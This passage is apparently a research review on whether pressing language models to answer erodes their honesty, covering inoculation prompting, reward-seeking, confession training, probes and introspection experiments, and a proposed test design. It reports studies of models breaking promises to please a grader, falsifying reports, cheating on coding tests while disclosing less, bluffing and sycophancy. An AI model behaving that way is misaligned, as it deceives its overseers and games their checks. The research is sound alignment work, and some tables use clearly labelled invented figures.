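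Their trivia experiment is the closest to training a model on invented answers. They instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully, kept 6,000 of its confident wrong answers, and trained it on them with the instruction in place. When they later restored the instruction and asked about other subjects, about 12% of the answers were misaligned, even though the instruction required honesty on those subjects. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. When the wrong answers used for training came from another model, about 22% of answers under the original instruction were misaligned.

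A model may therefore be safer when trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, although this did not help every model that Dubiński and colleagues tested. Including the reasoning behind the answers also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training instruction was 18.4% in the standard experiment and 3.1% when the examples included reasoning. That reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

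These conditions may explain why inoculation has worked better in practice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, but the tests did not include the training instruction, so they could not show how much of the misaligned behaviour the instruction would bring back.

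Later work finds the same weakness in other settings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation earlier in training and ties the bad behaviour to an invented word. Every related cue tested still raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal state is closer to its state under the training instruction. Similarity between the texts predicts this less well. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible fix, which is to train the model to give its normal answers while the training instruction is present.

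If forced guesses behave the same way, a model trained on them with prompts that explicitly demand an answer might be honest in ordinary conversation but bluff again when filling in a form with a required field. Tests that use only ordinary questions would miss this.

### Forced inventions in people and models

People who had to invent an answer were less likely to keep it than people who volunteered one. Inoculation looks similar, because in both cases an outside demand explains the answer, which makes the answer weaker evidence of what the speaker knows or is like.

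People who can decline to answer mostly volunteer answers they half believe, and this alone could make voluntary inventions last longer than forced ones. The inoculation experiments on models avoid this selection effect because both models train on the same answers.

But the two kinds of research measure different things. The psychologists tested whether people later reported the invented detail itself, such as the logo on a shirt. The inoculation researchers mostly tested whether a trait appeared in answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour they had practised when the instruction was removed. Inoculation might therefore stop a habit of bluffing from spreading but leave the model repeating the invented detail that a stranger was born in June.

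Most prompts that press a model to answer also differ from inoculation prompts in that they usually imply a true answer exists, rather than naming the bad behaviour. An interviewer who says "Tell me what colour the hat was" is demanding an answer, but isn't asking anyone to make one up. The placebo result suggests that such prompts may give little protection.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning could also make a model less honest by teaching it to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions.

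Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

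Δ = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative)

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The method mostly gave the right answer for models that Højmark and colleagues had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership.

They applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

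They then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

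The last row applies the formula for coding style to these percentages. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The main change came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded. The late version was the more honest of the two when it held that belief. The worry is that its honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward.

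The experiment concerns promises and programming rather than guesses, and it covers a single training run. But it suggests that a model rewarded only for correct answers might learn to bluff selectively, bluffing when it expects its accuracy to be graded and admitting ignorance when it expects a test of honesty. GPT-5-mini already guessed far more when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, although an honest model might reasonably follow such a stated rule.

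### Rewarding a separate honest report

If a model learns to do what the grader rewards, developers can also reward honesty. In December 2025 OpenAI published a method that trains a model to write a "confession" after its main answer, stating where it fell short. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, and the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

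To see why the separation matters, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest report earns 1 point, and the question is which month a stranger was born in.

| Answer and report | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "June", then "I knew this" | 0.08 |
| "I don't know", then "I had no information" | 1.00 |
| "June", then "I was guessing" | 1.08 |

The model earns the most reward by guessing and admitting that it guessed. Pressing a model to answer therefore need not make its report on that answer less honest, provided that the report is rewarded separately and the grader can tell whether it is honest. Without a separate reward, the report can get worse, as stated confidence did in the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness.

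Honesty may also spread from narrow training, much as misbehaviour does. *Split Personality Training* cites a 2025 study in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. But training models to confess changes the same weights that produce their answers, so it could affect those too. *Split Personality Training* proposes putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, which developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work.

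In ordinary use, bad conduct and poor reporting tend to go together. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines reports by AI agents on programming tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions. Agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of reports when they had not cheated and about 51% when they had. Model versions that cheated more often also disclosed less. This doesn't show that cheating made the reports worse, because some versions may be more prone to both cheating and poor reporting.

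A confession can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B said it had invented citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, although it had not been trained to invent them. Two Qwen models each did this once. A model that confesses too readily would seem honest in any test that counts only the misbehaviour it admits.

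## Measurements of what the model still knows about its own knowledge

Pressure that makes a model stop saying "I don't know" could destroy its sense of what it knows or only keep the model from expressing it. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the model's answers alone, so they examine its internal states.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal state. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and recorded its state at the end of each prompt, before it had written anything. The model went on to refuse 147 questions and answer 402 wrongly. Kazei then trained a probe to tell these two groups apart:

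P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is a compressed version of the state, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Training fits w and b to four-fifths of the questions, and the remaining fifth is the test. This repeats until every fifth has been the test once. A probe that always predicted that the model's answer was wrong would be right 73% of the time, so a useful probe has to do better.

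Even a probe that does much better may be detecting only features of the question. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. A classifier given only the year could predict many of the refusals without any information about what the model knows. Kazei therefore trained other classifiers on features of the question, such as its words, length and subject, and counted only the probe's improvement over the best of them.

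That lead was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which could be noise. When the probe had to predict whether Qwen's answer would be right, its lead was only 2.4 points, also within the noise. For Llama, though, that lead was over 20 points on two other sets of questions. A high probe score by itself is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

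### Honesty lost in fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues compared a model's internal states before and after training that damaged its honesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and found that it became much less honest on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises.

Shi and colleagues trained probes on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Each probe detects a signal along one fixed direction, so it would fail if fine-tuning had erased the signal or moved it to another direction. The probes still worked well, and the researchers conclude that the model had kept its self-knowledge and lost only the ability to express it.

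Kazei's objection applies here. A question about why fish ride bicycles is odd, and any model that reads it will probably represent the oddness somewhere. The main analysis does not include a comparison with a classifier that sees only the question. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning left the model's representation of faulty questions in place, but weaker evidence about sound questions, where the model has to tell whether it knows a particular fact.

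Shi and colleagues also found that much of the lost honesty returned after only 60 updates on examples that taught the model to say "I don't know". They take the speed of this recovery as a sign that the model never lost its self-knowledge. The table gives their results for a full course of this training and for their own repair method, which resets some weights to their values before fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, and the last column averages it over five benchmarks.

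| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | F1 on FalseQA | Refusal gap on FalseQA | Average refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.5 | 23.3 points | 31.1 points |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 68.6 | 20.9 points | 33.4 points |
| Some original weights restored | 68.3 | 17.6 points | 42.6 points |

If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has an F1 of about 67. Training on "I don't know" raised F1 on FalseQA to roughly that level while the refusal gap shrank, so the main change was that the model became more likely to refuse any question. That behavior is easy to teach quickly and doesn't require intact self-knowledge.

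Restoring original weights widened the average gap by over 11 points and barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA. But restoring them would bring back self-knowledge even if fine-tuning had destroyed it, so this result doesn't show whether self-knowledge survived fine-tuning. The transferred probes remain the best evidence in the study.

### Diagnosing a missing premise and answering anyway

A reasoning model sometimes writes that a question is unanswerable, so finding evidence that it knows this doesn't require a probe. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to twenty cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem never states the initial rate. Models often point this out in their reasoning, then assume a rate and give an exact price.

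Li and Gu tested Qwen3-4B on 404 unanswerable questions. The model's reasoning identified the fault in nearly four-fifths of them, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. These roughly 135 questions make up about six in ten of its failures. In many of the other failures, the model may have missed the fault.

They then trained the model to act on its own diagnoses. A frozen copy of the model received a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. The model itself attempted the payphone problem without that instruction, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the copy. The quantity to reduce was

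D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v and q(v) is the copy's. D is zero when the two agree. The copy had the same weights and no answer key, so it could pass on only what the model could already do when told that abstaining was allowed. Training consisted of ten updates, each using 32 attempts at the same problem. The tests covered mathematics, history and graduate-level science.

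| Qwen3-4B | Success on unanswerable questions | Success on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Given the instruction, with no training | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Trained on the same problem with the initial rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% |
| Trained on another solvable arithmetic problem | 60.9% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% |

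After training on the payphone problem, the model overrode its own diagnosis only 4.5% of the time. Probes trained on the original model worked almost as well on the new one, with an average AUROC of 0.957 on the original and 0.955 on the new model (chance is 0.5).

Relearning is an unlikely explanation for this recovery, because a model could hardly learn to detect missing information in history and science from one problem about a payphone. The instruction alone, which changes no weights, also produced about 70% of the improvement. Relearning is a more plausible explanation in the study by Shi and colleagues, which used 60 updates and many examples.

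However, the recovered model abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. The missing premise also may not explain the whole recovery. Li and Gu describe the solvable problems as failed controls, and restoring the payphone rate did remove the benefit completely, but training on another solvable problem raised success on unanswerable questions by 14 points.

Li and Gu blame the original habit on training that rewards final answers, the kind of reward that reduced abstention in earlier experiments. But they measured the internal signal only before and after the repair, so their comparison cannot show whether the developers' training had already weakened the signal. They also note that the method won't fix factual errors where neither the model's internal state nor the instructed copy shows any uncertainty.

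### How the decision to answer forms

Nguyen and colleagues traced a model's margin in favour of answering, measured just before its reply, to individual parts of the model. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a further block that processes each token separately. All of them add their output to a running total, so the margin is also a sum:

margin = κ + Σ vₖ

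Here vₖ is the contribution of part k, and κ collects a few remaining terms. Nguyen and colleagues trained adjustable gates that turn parts up or down, and found that a small set, typically about 5% of the parts, mattered most. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to outweigh them.

Amplifying the parts that favoured abstaining by up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplification mostly moves the threshold for answering. Removing the parts that favoured answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often, and their margins became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Those parts seem to carry information about whether a question is answerable as well as a push to answer it, so the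 account of an early push and a late correction is probably too simple.

A small classifier that used the contributions separately chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margin. The gain fell to about 7 points on two benchmarks that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier of the same size that used randomly chosen parts did no better than the margin. Some information about answerability therefore seems to be lost between the contributions and the output.

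A signal that a classifier can read may still play no role in the model's own behaviour. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this by changing the signal. They used mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined but which models sometimes give as 0. In eleven models with up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the internal state separated possible from impossible questions, with an average AUROC of 0.939. While a model wrote its reply, Du and Hu shifted its state along that direction:

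new state = h + αd

where d is the direction and α sets the size and sign of the shift. In Mistral-7B, a positive shift made the model treat sound questions as faulty, and a negative one made it answer impossible questions that it had previously caught. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. Models can therefore use this signal, at least in some cases. But neither shift worked properly for Qwen3-14B on mathematics. On questions about a passage that might not contain the answer, the positive shift had an effect of only 4 to 24 points across four models, and the negative shift was impossible to measure because they almost never abstained in the first place.

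Du and Hu also found the signal in models before instruction tuning, so it doesn't come from being taught to abstain. It had little in common with the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests, which may be why a model that is good at refusing such requests can still answer an impossible question.

When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's internal state towards refusal, replies that had been wrong answers began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Writing a refusal's opening words into the reply, without changing the internal state, produced refusals just as often. The direction Kazei found therefore seems to control how a reply starts and to have little to do with the model's assessment of what it knows.

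Most of these models are small by current standards. Li and Gu used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used models of 3 to 14 billion, but repeated parts of their work on two models of 27 and 35 billion. Outside researchers can't read the internal states of closed models, so they can't check whether the strongest systems have the same gap between internal signal and answer.

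### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

A model can also state a wrong answer while giving the right one some probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the possible first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%. Such failures made up 16% of the errors in the smallest instruction-tuned models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly when they know the right answer.

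The measure counts too many cases to support that. In about 80% of them, the model chose a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is not evidence that Smith was among the model's candidates. Without such cases, the share falls to about 3% of errors in the smallest models, 6% in Qwen2.5-72B and 10% in Llama-3.1-70B, so it still rises with model size but is a small part of the total.

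In one of the remaining cases, a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model divided about half its probability among "Saint", "St" and other correct openings, while "Mos" alone had 31%. The software picked the single most likely token, so the answer was wrong. This sort of split is most common in small models and in those without instruction tuning. In large instruction-tuned models, a wrong token more often has more probability than all the correct openings combined. The average probability of the chosen wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.30 in versions without that tuning. Instruction tuning apparently makes models put more probability on a single token, whether it is right or wrong.

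Not all such errors are dishonest. A model that gives the right answer a 20% probability and a wrong one 57% has made a bad guess rather than hidden an answer it rates as more likely. Those probabilities are still a reason for it to sound less certain.

Text in the conversation can remove even that warning. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election. The model named him as president, and the first token of that answer scored higher than the first token of "Joe Biden", its answer without the passage. Across three models, misleading passages often produced wrong answers with little sign of uncertainty in the output. Probes of the internal states detected unreliable answers better than the output probabilities did, so the model seems to retain some information about reliability even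 when its apparent confidence is no longer useful. However, the falsehoods came from a document, and a model's own forced answers might affect its internal states differently.

### A planted intention

An experiment that Anthropic first published in 2025 is closer to the human research because it tests whether a model can tell which words were its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then wrote a random word, such as "bread", into the model's turn and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said the word was an accident.

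Lindsey then repeated the test with the model's internal states changed. The researchers had recorded the activity that "bread" produces when the model is about to talk about it, and they added this pattern to the states at the original sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident, and when it accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case it called its own explanation too bizarre and retracted it.

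The pattern had to match the inserted word, and adding it after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as the visible text. Lindsey suggests that the model compares a word in its turn with what those states had predicted it would say.

This resembles a source monitoring error, such as a child's belief that an invented green hat was in the clip. Claude seems to have judged whether a word was its own from a trace in its internal states, so a false trace misled it. But people who invent an answer create the misleading memory themselves. Claude disowned the forced word until researchers planted a trace, which no ordinary user could do. Claude also accepted a false claim about its own intention, whereas the child formed a false belief about something they had been shown.

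This kind of check would not help a model disown an answer that it chose under pressure. When GPT-5.5 entered "frustrated" in the compulsory mood field, its own computation selected the word, so a claim that it meant to write "frustrated" would be true. The check can show whether the model chose a word, but not whether there was any evidence for it. Models may therefore be less able to disown their own forced answers than answers that an experimenter inserted.

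Models also often fail to identify inserted answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted answers that contradicted a model's usual preferences. When asked about tampering, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases and never raised a false alarm. Models often returned to their usual answer without reporting that the inserted one was foreign, so a model's failure to disown an inserted answer doesn't show that it has adopted the answer. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models reported tampering, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they changed the answer back.

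Several researchers doubt that such experiments demonstrate much introspection. In a related test, Lindsey told models that a thought might have been injected into their states and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with large open models. These models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it, and they tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple".

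*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) proposes comparing how a model responds to changes in its internal state and to equally strange changes in its prompt, since a model that merely detects anomalies should flag both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another concern, called causal bypassing, in which an intervention causes the model to give an accurate report, but not through the state being reported.

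The simplest explanation of the "bread" experiment is that the planted pattern made "bread" seem like a word the model was likely to have said, and that the model calls likely words intentional. Lindsey allows for a mechanism this narrow. It would still make the model wrong about its own past, but it wouldn't require anything like a memory of having chosen the word.

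## How to test for a lasting effect

Probes can show that a model has information its answers leave out, but not that pressure caused the omission. To test that, researchers have to compare a pressed model with an unpressed one after the pressure has ended. Two studies from autumn 2026 come close. Shnaidman had a user argue for a wrong answer and then withdraw it. Dutta and colleagues saved each conversation at the point where the model adopted a user's falsehood, then continued it in several ways. But in both studies the user supplied the false answer, and no published study seems to have made the full comparison with answers that a model invented because it could not decline.

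That gap also affects the choice of questions. Dutta and colleagues kept only questions that the model initially answered correctly in two wordings, but a test of forced invention needs questions that the model would otherwise decline to answer. Published work already provides most of the other parts of such a test, and one open model and a few hundred questions would be enough for a first version.

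### Questions and baseline

The question set should mix facts the model knows, obscure facts it may not know, and questions nobody could answer from the material provided, such as what mood a caller was in if the call was never transcribed. The known facts are included to detect a general shift towards dishonesty. Researchers can sort the factual questions by asking each one in about ten wordings, the number at which Kim and colleagues found that their classification of errors became fairly stable.

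Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide a good method for measuring baseline confidence. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and made GPT-4o and three other models choose one of four answers. This let them measure confidence on every question, including those the models would otherwise have declined. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as the alternatives they tested, such as features of the question's text.

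A test of forced invention should ask for short written answers, because a model choosing among four options doesn't have to invent anything. Written answers are harder to grade, though. For one DeepSeek model that Dutta and colleagues tested, three of eight apparent failures were correct answers that their strict grader rejected because they were full sentences. The model also has to abstain fairly often before it is pressed, because pressure can hardly lower a rate that is already near zero. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

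Researchers also need to choose a target answer to track for each question. They can require the model to answer in several separate sessions and pick its most common wrong or unfounded reply, such as "June" for a stranger's month of birth. The baseline is how often the model gives that reply in a fresh session where it is allowed to decline.

### Five conditions

| Condition | What the conversation contains before the retest | What it helps to establish |
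|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A demand for an answer, then the target answer in the model's turn | The effect of pressing the model |
| Free answer | The same question with permission to decline, then whatever the model replies | What would happen without pressure |
| Labelled guess | The same demand, then the target answer with a note that it is a guess | Whether a warning in the text prevents harm |
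| User's answer | The target answer as a claim by the user, which the model only acknowledges | Whether it matters who gave the answer |
| Question only | The question, which the model acknowledges without answering | The effect of the question's own assumptions |

The last condition is there because an unanswerable question can itself act as misinformation, which Riesthuis and colleagues suspected in the experiments on witnesses.

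Researchers can write the target answer into the model's turn instead of waiting for the model to produce it. This is valid if the model has given that exact answer to the same prompt, because its later computation depends on the text and not on who wrote it. If the model reasons before replying, an inserted answer lacks that reasoning, so researchers would have to keep the original reasoning with the answer or remove reasoning from every condition.

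The label may matter. Dutta and colleagues rewrote the history of 167 conversations so that the false claim appeared either as an assertion or as a quotation marked as unverified. The models then gave the false answer in 70 cases after the assertions and 13 after the quotations.

A model can start from the same state in every session, so testers can run each question through all five conditions in separate sessions and use it as its own control. Experiments on people usually need separate groups, because a participant who has invented an answer can't undo having done so.

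The wording of the demand also needs to vary, because a test that uses only one version of "you must answer" could measure the effect of that sentence rather than of pressure in general. When Dutta and colleagues replaced their standard message with twelve others, their three models adopted the falsehood 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average.

### Removing the pressure

Every condition, including the free one, should end with the same release, such as "Earlier instructions about the format no longer apply, and you may say that you don't know." Otherwise the release itself could explain a difference between conditions.

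Within a conversation, researchers can retest the model immediately and after five or ten unrelated exchanges. These exchanges may weaken the effect even though the earlier answer is still in the context. In one of Dutta's experiments, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 24 of 47 cases immediately after adopting a falsehood and in 33 after five neutral exchanges.

Deleting parts of the conversation can show which parts cause the harm. Shnaidman did this for the five model-benchmark pairs with large carry-over, which averaged 46 percentage points. Deleting the user's most insistent message reduced the average to 41 points, deleting the two most insistent reduced it to 28, and deleting all of them reduced it to about zero. The obvious version for forced answers is to delete only the demand in one run and only the answer in another.

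To test whether an effect carries over through saved notes, researchers let a memory program summarise the conversation and then open a new session. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, some commercial assistants extract memories after every turn and others at the end of a session, and many put all of the saved memories into the next session's prompt.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, traced errors through such a system. In each of 144 simulated conversations, they replaced one of the model's replies with either a correct version or one containing a single error about, for example, the user's plans or preferences. They then continued the conversation for twelve more turns. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error appeared in the next ordinary reply 58 percentage points more often than when the replacement was correct, but only 4 points more often by the twelfth. The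 error stayed in the stored memory for longer, and direct questions could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. A retest that only continued the conversation naturally would therefore miss some of the damage.

Xiao and colleagues analysed only conversations in which the error had reached the memory, 125 of the 144 for Qwen. That suits a study of how stored errors spread, but it overstates the overall risk. A test of forced answers should report both how often the program saves an invented answer to the notes and how often the model repeats a saved one. If the program saves the invented answer in 60% of conversations and the model repeats it in half of those, it returns through the notes in 30% of conversations. Researchers should also record whether the notes mention that the model had to answer.

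### Calculating carry-over

Carry-over is the change in the forced condition minus the change in the free condition:

carry-over = (forced, retest − forced, fresh) − (free, retest − free, fresh)

Each term is the percentage of replies that give the target answer. Suppose a model says "June" 40% of the time in a fresh session and 55% of the time after researchers have forced it to say "June". If its rate in the free condition stays at 40%, the carry-over is 15 percentage points. Looking only at the retest would wrongly attribute all 55 points to the pressure.

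The result also depends on what happens in the free condition, as these invented figures show:

| Share of replies that say "June" | Free replies have no effect | Free answers also persist | "I don't know" persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After a forced answer | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| After a free reply | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| After the question only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
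| Carry-over | 15 points | 8 points | 25 points |

In the last column, the carry-over rises to 25 points because a model that has written "I don't know" tends to keep to that answer, which lowers the rate in the free condition. The 25 points are a fair estimate of the effect of forbidding the model to decline. But the forced answer itself adds only 15 points compared with the condition that has the question alone. A report should give both numbers.

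All the questions have to stay in the free condition, including those the model declined. Dropping the declined questions would repeat the selection problem that makes comparisons of witnesses' forced and voluntary inventions hard to interpret.

The retest should cover the same question, related questions such as whether the stranger was born in summer, and unrelated ones. Each question should start from its own copy of the saved conversation, as in Dutta's study, so that one retest can't influence another. Scoring should count wrong answers separately from refusals. When Dutta and colleagues retested 126 conversations with the full history, 58 replies failed to give the right answer, but 20 of those endorsed the falsehood and another 36 abstained or hedged.

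### A lower threshold or worse discrimination

A pressed model may answer more questions only because it now needs less confidence to answer, or it may have become worse at discrimination, meaning telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To find out which, researchers need the model's confidence on every question, including those it would decline. They can continue each saved conversation in two copies, one in which the model may decline and one in which it must give its best answer and a confidence. Requiring an answer also puts some pressure on the model, so researchers should not continue the second copy after that.

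The table shows a made-up case with four questions, of which the model's best answers are right on two. AUROC measures discrimination.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Declines | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, answers above 0.45 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 2 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Lower threshold, answers above 0.3 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 1 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
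| Higher confidence, answers above 0.45 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.4 | 1 of 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Worse discrimination, answers above 0.45 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 2 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

A lower threshold changes only the number of refusals. Higher confidence has the same effect on refusals but also worsens the Brier score. Worse discrimination is the most damaging case, but counting only refusals would miss it because the model refuses exactly as often as the control.

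With more questions, researchers can estimate the threshold from the model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve of this form, with a further adjustment for each question's difficulty:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence))

The model is equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence is −a/b. If a is 4 and b is −10, the threshold is 0.4. If pressure changed a to 2.5 and left b unchanged, the threshold would fall to 0.25. The confidence in this formula has to be measured after the pressure. Using baseline confidence would make the model in the third row appear to have lowered its threshold when it had become more confident.

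Some models state a confidence so carelessly that it is of little use. Researchers can then rely on the decisions alone, using a method from signal detection theory that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to decisions about whether to act. Let H be the share of answerable questions that the model answers, and F the share of unanswerable ones that it answers. Then

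d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more readiness to answer.

| Invented example | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Worse discrimination | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

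Dong and colleagues show why accuracy can't replace these two numbers. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were about equally accurate at deciding when to use a software tool (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used it and Phi used it most of the time. Dong and colleagues also trained four models to act more readily and found no significant change in discrimination. Training could therefore realistically change only the threshold.

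The value of c depends on the mix of questions, so it is only comparable between conditions that use the same set. The formulas also assume that the model's evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of question, which the fuller analysis in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) does not. Finally, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) adds 0.5 to the count of answers and 1 to the count of questions before dividing.

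### Source questions and later challenges

The nearest equivalent of the psychologists' source test is to ask the model where an answer came from. For an answer about the caller's mood, the options could be the transcript, the user, a guess, or "I can't tell". The question should be about the evidence for the answer, not about whether the model meant to give it.

Models may also favour one source whatever the truth is. The d′ formula accounts for this bias if the test includes items from both the user and the model. It gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 for the delayed word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues without feedback, so the models could distinguish the sources slightly despite their tendency to credit the user. The calculation is rough because it pools six models. Researchers should also avoid telling the model which of its judgments were right, since this feedback led one model in that study,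 Gemma 3 12B, to swap the two sources systematically.

To test for sycophancy, a user can dispute a correct answer to an unrelated question after the release. The model would change some answers even without disagreement. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by writing a first verdict into the model's turn and comparing the effect of an opposing user reply with that of a neutral one. Suppose a previously forced model changes 25% of its answers when the user disagrees and 8% after a neutral message, compared with 20% and 8% in the free condition. Disagreement then adds 17 points in the forced condition and 12 in the free condition, so forcing has increased yielding by 5 points.

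The model's disputed answer must be visible in all conditions or hidden in all of them, because hiding it can greatly change the result. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents faced a majority that disagreed with them. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not, whereas a Llama model gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

The user should also dispute the forced answer, but giving way there is a good sign, because the model made that answer up. A model could defend its made-up answer more stubbornly yet give way more easily on everything else, and a single average would hide both changes.

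### The training arm

Changes to the weights require separate copies of one open model. Each copy trains on the same questions:

| Copy | Training prompt | Training answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible demand | The question, with an instruction to answer even without any idea | The target answer |
| No demand | The question alone | The same target answer |
| Free replies | The question alone | The model's own reply when it may decline |

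The first two copies have identical answers, so the difference between them shows the effect of the instruction. Comparing either one with the third copy shows how much carries over. The tests should be run both with and without the demand, because inoculation sometimes only hides a behaviour until a similar prompt returns.

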